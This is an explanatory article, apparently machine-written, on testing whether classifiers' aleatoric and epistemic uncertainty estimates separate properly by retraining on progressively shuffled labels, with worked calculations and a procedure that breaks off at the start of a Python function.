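# Testing uncertainty estimators by shuffling labels: what aleatoric and epistemic estimates should do

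## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and how models estimate them

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers assign a probability to each class, and some also divide their uncertainty into two parts. *Aleatoric uncertainty* (AU) is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even for someone who knew the true relation between inputs and labels. *Epistemic uncertainty* (EU) comes from not knowing that relation, and more data can reduce it. Researchers can test whether a model's estimates of AU and EU measure separate things by shuffling a growing share of the labels, retraining the model, and comparing how the two estimates change.

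*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a coin of unknown bias to explain both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose someone has to predict the coin's next flip. After a few tosses, she still can't tell whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. This uncertainty is epistemic, because a thousand tosses would mostly resolve it. But even if she learns that the coin is exactly fair, the next flip is just as hard to predict, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

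AU, often called "irreducible", is irreducible only for a fixed set of input features. An appendix to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two estimates together, notes that measuring additional features can lower it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap along one feature, however many examples are collected, but separate completely once a second feature is added.

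The distinction matters when a decision can wait, as it can in many settings. An agent that has to predict now may have no use for the source of its uncertainty, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede. Suppose a hospital runs a classifier over scans. If the EU on a scan is high, a better model or a radiologist may well do better. *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification* (de Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of deferral as a main use of the split. If the AU is high, the scan itself doesn't settle the question, so a radiologist looking at the same scan won't be able to settle it either. The hospital then needs a sharper scan or a different examination, or it has to leave the question open. Similarly, paying to label new training examples can improve the model where EU is high, but mostly adds noisy labels where AU is high.

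### Drawing several predictions for one input

An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights. For each input, it computes one score per class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Those probabilities can express AU, but one set of them isn't enough to separate AU from EU. A network might output 0.5/0.5 because it has learned from thousands of similar examples that both classes are equally likely, or because its training data contained nothing like the input.

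The Bayesian way out is to keep many plausible sets of weights instead of one. Write θ for the weights and D for the training data. The *posterior*, p(θ | D), is the distribution over weights that remains after seeing the data, and the prediction averages over it:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

In this expression p(y | x, θ) carries the aleatoric part, since it is what one particular network would predict, and p(θ | D) carries the epistemic part. Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic neural network exactly. Practical methods draw a limited number of weight settings from something that approximates it, and each draw yields its own prediction for the same input. Four such methods recur in work on the shuffling test:

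- MC-Dropout (MC for Monte Carlo, meaning random sampling) switches off a random selection of the network's units on every pass, during training and again at prediction time. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, treat each pass as a draw from an approximate posterior.
- MC-DropConnect sets individual weights to zero instead of whole units. Mobiny, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *DropConnect is effective in modeling uncertainty of Bayesian deep networks*, developed it as a form of approximate Bayesian inference.
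- Flipout gives each weight a learned mean plus a random perturbation, usually Gaussian. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, multiply one shared perturbation by random plus and minus signs, so that every example in a training batch gets a nearly independent version of it and the training signal is less noisy.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture and the same training data but different random starting weights. Each network counts as one draw, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, average their probabilities to get the final prediction.

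An EU estimate depends partly on the method used to sample the posterior. Ensembles give good draws but few of them, typically five to ten, because each requires a full training run. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) warn in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that so few draws will miss less likely regions of the posterior, and that this particularly affects the EU estimate. Dropout draws take little compute, but their spread depends on the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when that rate isn't tuned on the training data, because a real posterior must depend on the data.

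The sampler supplies only the predictions, and a separate formula has to divide their uncertainty in two. Two formulas are in common use.

### The entropy split

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, summed over the classes c

With two classes, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each class has probability 0.5. Given M predictions for the same input, the calculation is as follows.

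1. Average the M probability vectors, class by class. Call the result p̄.
2. Take the entropy of that average. H(p̄) is the total uncertainty.
3. Take the entropy of each prediction separately and average those M entropies. This is the AU estimate, u_a.
4. Subtract. The EU estimate is u_e = H(p̄) − u_a.

The reasoning behind step 3 is that fixing one set of weights removes all doubt about the relation between inputs and labels, so any entropy left in that network's prediction must be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which weights are right, the formula averages this entropy over the draws.

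The remainder in step 4 is called *mutual information* (MI) in information theory. It measures how much an observer would learn about the model's parameters, on average, from seeing the next label. It also equals the average divergence of the individual predictions from their mean, so it is never negative and is zero when all draws agree. According to Wimmer and colleagues, the decomposition entered the field as a tool for active learning, the practice of choosing which examples to label next. It is still the standard starting point in recent work. For example, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) starts from the decomposition and then divides the MI term among the classes.

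Suppose both members of a two-member ensemble predict 0.5/0.5. Their average is also 0.5/0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 1 bit, so AU is 1 bit. EU is the total uncertainty minus AU, which is 0 bits.

Now suppose one member predicts 0.99/0.01 and the other 0.01/0.99. The average is again 0.5/0.5 and the total is again 1 bit. Each member on its own, however, has very little entropy:

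−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.081 bits (from unrounded terms)

AU is therefore 0.081 bits, and EU is the remaining 0.919.

| Member A | Member B | Average | Total (bits) | AU (bits) | EU (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50/0.50 | 0.50/0.50 | 0.50/0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.99/0.01 | 0.01/0.99 | 0.50/0.50 | 1.000 | 0.081 | 0.919 |

The averaged prediction alone does not distinguish these situations. When the members agree on 0.5/0.5, the ensemble predicts that the label is as random as a coin toss, but when they contradict each other, at least one is badly wrong, and more data could show which.

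MI measures how much the draws disagree, which is not quite the same as ignorance, and this matters for any test of the split. Wimmer and colleagues give an example that also applies to the coin, in which a learner considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, the usual way to represent knowing nothing. The entropy split then assigns 0.72 bits to AU and only 0.28 to EU, even though the learner has no evidence that the coin is random at all. They argue that complete ignorance should produce the highest EU, which it doesn't under this formula.

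The other property is that total uncertainty cannot exceed the entropy of a uniform prediction, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.32 bits for ten. Because AU and EU add up to total uncertainty, an AU estimate that reaches this limit forces the EU estimate to zero, regardless of the model's actual epistemic uncertainty. Adding more label noise pushes the AU estimate towards this limit.

### Gaussian logits

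The alternative avoids the subtraction. Kendall and Gal took it from regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. Their network has two outputs for each input, a mean μ and a variance σ². With T draws of the weights, the variance of the prediction comes apart into two terms:

Var(y) ≈ (average of the T variances σ²_t) + (variance of the T means μ_t)

The average variance measures the noise that the sampled networks predict in the data, so it estimates AU. The variance of the means measures how much the networks' predictions differ from one another, so it estimates EU.

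For classification, the mean and variance describe each class's logit. The steps are these:

1. For each of the T weight draws, compute a mean and a variance for every class logit.
2. Average the variances over the draws to get the aleatoric variance. Take the variance of the means over the draws to get the epistemic variance.
3. Draw many logit vectors from a Gaussian that has the averaged means as its centre and the aleatoric variance as its spread. Apply softmax to each vector, average the resulting probabilities and take the entropy. This gives u_a.
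4. Repeat step 3 with the epistemic variance in place of the aleatoric variance. This gives u_e.

Steps 3 and 4 follow the description by de Jong and colleagues. They are needed because step 2 produces a variance for each class, in logit units, while a tester usually wants one number per input. They use sampling because no exact formula is known for passing a Gaussian through softmax.

The network learns its variances without examples of "correct" uncertainty. During training, it adds Gaussian noise of the predicted size to the logits, averages the resulting probabilities, and computes the usual loss from the probability given to the observed label. Where the labels contradict what the network would otherwise predict, a larger variance reduces the loss, an effect Kendall and Gal describe as learned attenuation. In theory, this makes Gaussian logits seem well suited to noisy labels.

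AU and EU don't have to add up to a fixed total under this method, so a high AU doesn't force EU down. But the two numbers are still linked, because the entropies in steps 3 and 4 both start from the same averaged means. In the earlier example where two members agree on 0.5/0.5, the epistemic variance is zero because the members don't disagree. Their mean logits for the two classes are equal, though, so softmax still gives 0.5/0.5, and step 4 returns the maximum EU, an entropy of 1 bit. Since "EU" can refer to either the variance or this entropy, it is worth checking which one is meant before comparing results, and keeping both when running the test.

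A sampler from one method can also be combined with a formula from another. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) run a Gaussian-logit network under 30 random dropout masks and average over the logit noise within each mask. This gives 30 ordinary probability vectors, and a tester can apply the entropy split to them.

### Why a tester has to change the data

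De Jong and colleagues define the true uncertainties, U_a and U_e, by splitting the process that generates labels into a deterministic part and noise. U_a is the noise, and U_e is the gap between the trained model and the deterministic part. Both definitions depend on a function that is unknown for real datasets, so the estimates u_a and u_e can't be compared directly with the true values. For example, a photograph in a typical collection has one label, and one label isn't enough to tell whether its true probability was 0.99 or 0.6.

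Even several labels per image may not measure AU directly. The FER+ dataset of facial expressions has ten annotators for each image, but de Jong and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree either because a face is truly ambiguous or because its telling features are present but hard to find. The second kind of difficulty belongs with EU. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that true uncertainties are usually unavailable, so they use other checks, such as whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. That is a sensible test of the combined prediction, but it can't show whether the division into AU and EU is right.

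Comparing the two estimates on unmodified data is not enough to test them either. Mucsányi and colleagues found that AU and EU estimates from the entropy split rank test images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. De Jong and colleagues reply that the true uncertainties may be high on the same images, in which case even perfect estimates would correlate.

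A tester can deliberately change one of the true values. Even if U_a is unknown, corrupting labels raises it unless the task was already pure noise, and the estimates should respond accordingly.

The label-shuffling test applies this idea to a fixed task. The tester picks a share of the samples, called the *shuffle rate* s, and permutes the labels among them. The tester then retrains the model from scratch, records the average AU and EU estimates on test inputs, and repeats this at higher values of s. The inputs and classes don't change, but the labels become steadily less predictable from the inputs. If the two estimates are consistent (each follows its own true value) and orthogonal (neither moves merely because the other's true value does), the AU estimate should rise and the EU estimate should stay roughly flat.

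The idea goes back to a label-noise experiment in the supplement to a 2023 conference paper by Wimmer and colleagues. They randomly changed the classes of between 1% and 75% of the observations in a synthetic dataset with two features and four classes, and compared a random forest with an ensemble of small neural networks. Their other noise experiments included lowering the resolution of images and moving classes closer together, and they expected EU to rise somewhat along with AU. de Jong and colleagues turned label noise into a scored protocol, in a paper first dated August 2024 and revised in June 2025 and February 2026. They chose to disturb labels because noise in the inputs may make the task harder to learn as well as more random, in which case both true uncertainties change and the experiment isolates neither. Toure and Stephens have since used controlled label noise more narrowly,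 to test whether their per-class version of EU reacts less to it than MI does.

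## What each estimate should do as labels are shuffled

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) should clearly rise with the shuffle rate. Permuting labels among randomly chosen samples breaks the link between those samples and their classes, so the labels become harder to predict even for someone who knows exactly how the data were generated.

EU should stay roughly flat as labels are shuffled. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of each of ten animals, and a tester shuffles half of all the labels. The model still trains on the same photographs and the same number of labels. Of the 1,000 cat photographs, 500 keep their label and about 50 of the rest get "cat" back by chance, which leaves about 550 labeled "cat" and about 50 labeled with each of the other nine names. "Cat" is still by far the most common label for a cat, and the same goes for the other animals, so the best rule for sorting the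 photographs is unchanged. Since the model is learning the same rule from the same number of examples, its uncertainty about that rule should be about the same as before.

De Jong and colleagues make this prediction but allow for a small deviation, because noise might make the boundary between classes slightly harder to learn. Toure and Stephens also expect flat EU, and in their label-noise study a model scores perfectly if its EU estimate doesn't change. Wimmer and colleagues, however, expected EU to rise somewhat.

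In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), a model reads a few worked examples, some with their answers replaced by random ones, and then answers a query. The paper suggests that this noise might be expected to raise mainly EU, because the task becomes harder to infer, and to leave AU stable. In the experiment, AU rose in proportion to the noise, and EU rose as well.

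Researchers disagree about what a correct estimator should do as labels are shuffled. Some cases are simple enough to work out exactly, and they show that part of the disagreement is about what "EU" refers to.

### Consistency and orthogonality

An estimate is consistent if it follows the true value of the uncertainty it estimates, and orthogonal if changes in the true value of the other uncertainty don't affect it. De Jong and colleagues require orthogonality only when U_a and U_e are not changing together.

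Consistency alone is not enough. For example, an estimator could add the two true uncertainties and report the sum as both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a tester changes one true value at a time.

| What the tester changes | True AU | True EU | Reported as AU | Reported as EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little label noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
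| Some label noise | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much label noise | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Large training set | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium training set | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Small training set | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reported AU rises exactly in step with the true AU in the first three rows, and the reported EU does the same with the true EU in the last three. The estimates therefore pass both consistency checks perfectly, even though the two reports are the same number and don't separate AU from EU. The tester can detect the failure only by checking the estimate that should stay constant. In the first three rows the reported EU rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while the true EU stays at 0.2, and in the last three the reported AU rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the true AU stays at 0.1.

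De Jong and colleagues call this the total uncertainty trap and prove it in general. The covariance of the sum with U_a is

Cov(U_a + U_e, U_a) = Var(U_a) + Cov(U_a, U_e)

This is positive whenever U_a varies and the two true uncertainties don't tend to move in opposite directions. The same holds for U_e, with a and e swapped. A test that only checks whether AU rises with noise and EU rises when data is scarce can't detect this estimator.

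Orthogonality isn't enough alone either. An EU estimate stuck at 0.2 for every model and every input would stay beautifully flat under label noise.

The proviso in the definition of orthogonality matters most for the shuffling test. If shuffling labels raises the true EU, U_e, then consistency requires the estimate u_e to rise with the shuffle rate, and this rise isn't AU leaking into the estimate. A tester therefore needs to check that U_e stays constant before counting a rise in u_e as an error.

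### Why disturb the labels and not the inputs

Adding grain to a photograph raises aleatoric uncertainty (AU) because it destroys some of the detail that distinguishes the classes, and more training can't recover that detail. It also raises epistemic uncertainty (EU) because the model has to learn to recognise the classes through the grain, and more examples would help with that. Nobody can tell how much of each kind of uncertainty corrupted inputs add, so de Jong and colleagues shuffle labels instead.

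Wimmer and colleagues lowered the resolution of MNIST images, which are handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, and split the entropy into AU and EU estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. With a deep ensemble, cutting the resolution from full to 5% raised the AU estimate from 0.005 to 0.76, but the EU estimate only from 0.003 to 0.006. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network, the EU estimate rose from 0.06 to 0.47 and the AU estimate reached only about 0.38.

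Some of the rise in the Laplace estimate of epistemic uncertainty (EU) may be real. At 10% resolution a digit has only 3 by 3 pixels, and learning to read digits from so few is a different task from the original one. The Laplace estimate looks wrong if EU should be flat, but the true EU may have changed too, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the ensemble or the Laplace approximation behaved better.

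Corrupting only the test images has a related problem. De Jong and colleagues point out that a model may have learned from its training data that compression artefacts go with ambiguous pictures. Its AU estimate should then rise for images with these artefacts, even if the tester meant to change only EU.

Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) were less worried about noise in the inputs. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, they also predicted that EU would stay roughly flat as image noise varied. They generated small greyscale images that contained either a bright spot on a noisy background or only the background, and trained a Flipout network to predict the spot's brightness. The 15,000 training images had background noise levels drawn evenly from 1 to 2048. Each test set had a single noise level, from 1 to 2048 in nine steps.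 They reasoned that EU should not change much between the test sets, because the model had seen all of these noise levels in training.

They found roughly that, with EU about constant and AU rising, except at noise level 1, where AU was abnormally high. They suggest that images without background noise are so alike that if AU were high for one, it would be high for many others. Alternatively, the model may have hardly seen such images. Levels of 10 or below make up only about 0.5% of a uniform draw from 1 to 2048, or about 70 training images, so the AU estimate may have reflected a lack of training data, which should count as EU.

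Their result supports the flat-EU prediction less than it seems to, because they trained one model on all the noise levels. It had the same posterior for every test set, and only the inputs differed. In the shuffling test, the tester trains a new model at each noise level, so the noise can change what the model learns. An experiment that uses the same posterior throughout can't show whether the noise should also change the model's EU.

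### A calculation with 100 labels

Suppose a region of the input space is so small that every input in it has the same probability p of belonging to class B rather than class A. The learner starts with a uniform prior, which gives equal probability density to every value of p from 0 to 1. It then receives 100 labels from the region, of which k are B. The posterior is exactly a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and 101 − k, so we don't need dropout or ensembles to approximate it.

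The number of labels is 100 throughout. With clean labels, k is 0. Adding label noise increases k until, at k = 50, the labels no longer indicate the original class.

Both parts of the entropy split have closed formulas here. Write μ = (k + 1)/102 for the mean of the posterior, H(μ) for the entropy of a two-class prediction with probability μ, and ψ for the digamma function, which is available in any numerical library. Then

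AU = ψ(103) − μ ψ(k + 2) − (1 − μ) ψ(102 − k)

MI = H(μ) − AU

posterior variance of p = μ(1 − μ)/103

Entropies in this section are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and the maximum entropy for two classes is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The last column of the table gives the variance of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal the difference between the two class logits.

| Minority labels out of 100 | AU (nats) | MI (nats) | Variance of p | Variance of the log-odds |
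|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.0041 | 0.00009 | 1.65 |
| 25 | 0.563 | 0.0049 | 0.0018 | 0.052 |
| 50 | 0.688 | 0.0049 | 0.0024 | 0.040 |

As labels are shuffled, four measures of the same posterior change differently. AU rises steeply, as expected. MI rises by less than a fifth and then stays nearly constant. The variance of p grows about 26-fold, while the variance of the log-odds falls about 42-fold.

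For a given number of labels, the variance of p is largest when they are evenly split, just as the margin of error in an opinion poll is widest when opinion is evenly split. After 100 unanimous labels, p has to be very close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. After a 50/50 split, values such as 0.45 and 0.55 are still plausible, and the standard deviation is about 0.05. The variance of the log-odds is instead larger after unanimous labels, because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 are close together, but their log-odds are far apart, and 100 unanimous labels are not enough to distinguish them well.

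MI stays flat because two effects cancel. Toure and Stephens show that MI is approximately half the sum, over the classes, of each class probability's variance divided by its mean. For two classes this comes to

MI ≈ Var(p) / (2μ(1 − μ))

Label noise increases the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Substituting the formula for the variance leaves 1/(2 × 103), or 0.00485, which depends on the number of labels but not on how noisy they are.

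The approximation is good for the two noisy rows but too high for the clean one, because it doesn't account for skew and the clean posterior is skewed, concentrated near p = 0. Toure and Stephens provide a diagnostic for this and treat values above 0.3 as a warning. For the minority class in the clean row, the diagnostic is 0.64.

MI does change with the amount of data. With 10 labels instead of 100, it is about eight times as high, at 0.035 nats if the labels are unanimous and 0.040 if they are evenly split, but it still differs little between the two cases. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same pattern in terms of the two Beta parameters, with EU tending to increase as both shrink towards zero.

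MI also stays nearly flat with more than two classes. With ten classes, a uniform prior over their probabilities and 100 labels, MI is 0.035 nats when all the labels agree and 0.040 when each class has ten labels. By contrast, the variances of the ten class probabilities sum to about 0.0014 in the first case and 0.0081 in the second, nearly six times as much.

#### Which of these is EU?

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) splits a binary label's variance exactly into an epistemic part, the variance of p, and an aleatoric part, the average of p(1 − p) over the posterior. In every row of the 100-label table, the epistemic part is exactly 1/102 of the aleatoric part. The choice is therefore between an absolute measure of ignorance like this variance, which grows with the noise, and a more relative one, which doesn't.

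There are arguments for both. Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a measure of EU should have, including that it shouldn't change when the posterior shifts without changing shape. Variance has this property but MI doesn't, because the same spread produces a higher MI near 0 or 1 than in the middle. By this standard, the flat MI column is an artefact, because the posterior's move towards the middle cancelled out the increase in MI from its getting wider.

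Toure and Stephens defend the dependence on location. The variance of a probability with mean μ cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), so for a class with a mean probability of 0.01 it is at most about 0.01, even if the sampled networks disagree about that class as much as they can. On this view, the low variance in the clean row is an artefact of this limit, and dividing by the mean corrects for it.

De Jong and colleagues define true EU, U_e, as the absolute gap between the trained model and the deterministic part of the true function. This definition doesn't settle how true EU should change as labels are shuffled. If that function gives the probability of each label, the typical gap in the example is about the standard deviation of p, which grows fivefold between the clean and the evenly split labels, so true EU would rise. If the function gives the original class of each input, the gap depends instead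 on how well the model can still predict that class.

A tester therefore has to choose a prediction that fits the measure. In this example, MI should stay roughly flat as the labels go from clean to evenly split, but the variance of the class probabilities should change substantially, so a test that favors a flat variance estimate would favor a wrong one.

Theory doesn't give one prediction for Gaussian logits, because the network can fit the same noisy labels in at least two ways. If it moves its mean logits closer together, its epistemic variance should fall, as in the last column of the table, but the EU entropy computed from the same means would rise from roughly 0.06 to 0.57 to 0.69 nats, almost equal to the total uncertainty. If it leaves the means far apart and increases its predicted variance, the EU entropy can stay low.

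### The same result in linear regression

The same thing happens in linear regression, where predictions have no such limits, so the effect does not depend on probabilities having to stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose a quantity y depends linearly on the inputs, plus Gaussian noise with a known variance σ², and the prior over the coefficients is flat. Write X for the table of training inputs. At a new input x, the posterior variance of the predicted mean is σ²h, where

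h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The factor h depends on the number and location of the training inputs, but not on the noise. The aleatoric part of the variance is σ² and the epistemic part is σ²h. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise therefore quadruples both parts.

The entropy split compares the entropy of the full prediction, whose variance is σ² + σ²h, with the entropy of the noise alone. For Gaussians this gives

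MI = ½ ln((σ² + σ²h)/σ²) = ½ ln(1 + h)

The noise variance cancels. In the simplest case, where the model is a single constant estimated from 100 observations, h is 1/100 and MI is 0.00498 nats. This is almost the same as the value in the classification example because both cases involve estimating one number from 100 observations.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) explains that MI compares how far the sampled models' means differ with how much noise each model predicts. Variance and MI follow the same factors when the predictions are close to Gaussian and the noise is roughly constant, but a shuffling test changes the noise on purpose, so the two diverge. They can also differ for a reason unrelated to noise levels. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that the variance split misses disagreement about the shape of a distribution.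 For example, two models can predict the same mean but disagree about whether the outcomes form one cluster or two, and only MI detects that disagreement.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) tested a regression method at three noise levels, the highest with three times the standard deviation of the lowest, and called it reassuring that the noise did not affect EU. That would be reassuring for a relative measure such as MI. But if EU is measured as a variance, the linear case predicts a ninefold increase when the amount of data stays the same, so finding no change would be a reason to check the result. EU might have been too small at all three noise levels for the change to show.

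### What noisy labels cost the learner

So far the learner has been estimating the probability of each label, noise included. The intuitive argument for flat EU was instead about the rule that assigns each input its original class. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied how hard it is to recover such a rule from noisy labels, and their results fit the flat-EU prediction less well.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents the classical result, due to Angluin and Laird. There are two classes, and each label independently comes out wrong with probability η, which is below one half. Suppose a candidate rule makes errors on a share R of the clean labels. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: the label is right and the rule is wrong, or the label is wrong and the rule is right. Together these have probability

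(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

A rule with a larger R always has a larger disagreement rate, so noise never changes which rule is best. This makes precise the claim that shuffling does not move the average boundary.

By the same formula, label noise makes it harder to tell a better rule from a worse one. A perfect rule and one that is wrong 10% of the time disagree with 0% and 10% of clean labels, respectively. At η = 0.25 the rates are 25% and 30%, and at η = 0.45 they are 45% and 46%. The better rule still disagrees less on average, but the difference is multiplied by 1 − 2η, which reduces it from ten percentage points to one at η = 0.45. Because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many.

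For a finite set of candidate rules, the theorem in Diochnos guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules and η_b is a known upper limit on η. The guarantee applies to a learner that picks the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the known bounds for clean and noisy labels, which differ by the factor 1/(1 − 2η)².

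*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor as the upper bound, so the factor can't be removed. This bound is for learners that receive their examples as quantum states, but it also applies to ordinary learners, because measuring such a state produces an ordinary noisy example.

In a balanced two-class task, about half of the shuffled samples end up with the wrong label, so η is about s/2. The table gives the equivalent number of clean labels for a training set of 50,000. The numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates because the bounds hold only up to constants.

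| Shuffle rate s | Flip rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Clean labels that 50,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 12,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 25 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 100 | 500 |

Everyone in this literature agrees that EU should rise when the training set shrinks, and de Jong and colleagues base the dataset-size experiment they run alongside the shuffling test on this premise. Shuffling keeps the number of labels the same but reduces the information each one carries. If shuffling 80% of the labels leaves a learner knowing about as much about the rule as it would from a training set one twenty-fifth the size, it is hard to argue that its true EU about that rule hasn't changed.

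How much this matters depends on how much data there was to begin with. In the region with 100 labels, doubt about the rule is negligible for most of the shuffling and then grows quickly. The posterior probability that the minority label is really the more probable one is less than one in a million with 25 minority labels, about 2% with 40, and 50% with 50.

If 3 of the 10 labels in a region are in the minority, there is an 11% chance that the majority is misleading, compared with about 3 in 100,000 if 30 of 100 are. EU about the rule should therefore stay nearly flat at low shuffle rates where data is plentiful, and start to rise earlier where it is scarce. Allowing for only a slight rise is reasonable for a large dataset at moderate noise, but not for a small dataset or for shuffle rates near 1, where EU should rise more.

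### From one region to a network

A neural network uses the same weights for all inputs rather than estimating a separate probability for each region, so labels in one region affect predictions in others. A network that has learned what cats look like can draw on thousands of noisy labels at once, and may recover the rule in regions where the local labels alone are too noisy to reveal it. But noise in one part of the data can also disturb predictions in parts where the tester didn't shuffle any labels.

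*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) simulates genetic sequences in several classes and swaps labels between only two of them, at rates of 15%, 30% and 50%. At 15%, the predicted uncertainty for those two classes already rises by 4 to 6 units on a log₂ scale, a factor of 16 to 64. It also shifts for the classes whose labels are unchanged. That shift is about 2 units at every rate for MC-Dropout, but it grows with the noise from 1.8 to 3.2 units for a Bayesian neural network and from 2.3 to 3.6 for an ensemble.

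One possible explanation in the paper is that the Bayesian network's posterior widens when the data becomes harder to fit, and that the extra uncertainty reaches every class through shared convolutional filters, but the experiments can't confirm this. Accuracy on clean test labels fits the simple theory better. It stays between 0.87 and 0.95 at the two lower rates, where the majority label of each class is still correct, and drops to between 0.76 and 0.79 at 50%, where the labels no longer distinguish the two classes.

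The single-region and regression examples are therefore guides to what a good estimator would do, but they don't establish the true EU of a particular network. They are most useful for ruling out overconfident predictions, such as the prediction that EU will stay perfectly flat for every measure, dataset and shuffle rate, which is false even in problems with an exact solution.

### The ceiling in the entropy split

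With the entropy split, the limit on total uncertainty can also hold EU down. For K classes the limit is ln K nats, so

MI ≤ ln K − AU

Suppose the original labels were certain and there are ten balanced classes. After shuffling at rate s, each input has its original label with probability 1 − s + s/10 and each of the other labels with probability s/10. If the AU estimate equals the entropy of these probabilities, the largest possible MI is as follows.

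| Shuffle rate s | AU (nats) | Largest possible MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.867 | 1.436 |
| 0.5 | 1.677 | 0.626 |
| 0.8 | 2.175 | 0.128 |
| 0.9 | 2.266 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 0 |

In the region with 100 labels, MI was flat because the effects of spread and location cancelled, not because of the ceiling. With 25 minority labels, the ceiling allowed an MI of up to 0.13 nats, but the actual value was 0.0049. The ceiling matters only when AU is close to its maximum or epistemic uncertainty is very high.

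This can look harmless in an exact Bayesian calculation, because AU can reach its maximum only if every plausible setting of the weights predicts a uniform distribution, and a learner in that position has nothing left to learn about the label probabilities. At s = 1 this is the right answer, because the labels are random and enough data can establish that.

But MI measures how much the next label would reveal, and a noisy label reveals little however much there is to learn. Suppose a learner knows the flip rate η but has no idea which of two classes is the original one for some input. Without noise, MI is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. It drops to 0.131 nats at η = 0.25 and 0.005 nats at η = 0.45, a fall of more than 99%, although the learner is as ignorant of the original class as it can be in all three cases.

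With practical samplers, all the draws may also predict a nearly uniform distribution for the wrong reason, such as extrapolating class overlap into regions without data. De Jong and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial two-class dataset whose classes are clearly separate on the left and overlap more and more towards the right. They trained a small network with MC-Dropout and mapped its estimates across the plane, including areas beyond the training points. EU should be high in those areas on both sides. The entropy split gave high EU on the left but not on the right, where the network had extended the overlap beyond the data. It predicted high AU there, which forced EU to be low.

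An MI curve therefore gives little information about epistemic uncertainty at high shuffle rates. Above a shuffle rate of about 0.8 on a ten-class task, a low EU estimate may mean that the model has little epistemic uncertainty, or that it has a lot but its AU estimate is so close to the maximum entropy that the EU estimate can't be large. For the same reason, a fall in EU near s = 1 doesn't show that the model has learned more about the original rule. The prediction that EU stays flat is easiest to defend for MI at low and moderate shuffle rates on a large dataset, where AU is well below the maximum entropy and the original classes are still easy to identify from the noisy labels.

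## Shuffling the labels without mixing the train and test sets

The test compares models whose training sets differ in only one respect, the share of shuffled labels. The basic procedure comes from *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024), the first version of the paper by de Jong and colleagues. They shuffle labels in the training set and in the test set separately, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and train a new model at every step. In order, a tester should:

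1. Split the data into a training set and a test set before touching any labels, and use the same split at every noise level.
2. Fix a random seed for the noise, separate from the seed for the network's starting weights.
3. Pick a share s of the training samples at random and permute their labels among themselves, leaving the inputs where they are.
4. Do the same inside the test set, and keep a copy of the original test labels.
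5. Save the new labels, the list of picked samples, and a flag for each label that really changed.

In Python this takes a few lines:

```python
def shuffle_share(labels, s, seed):
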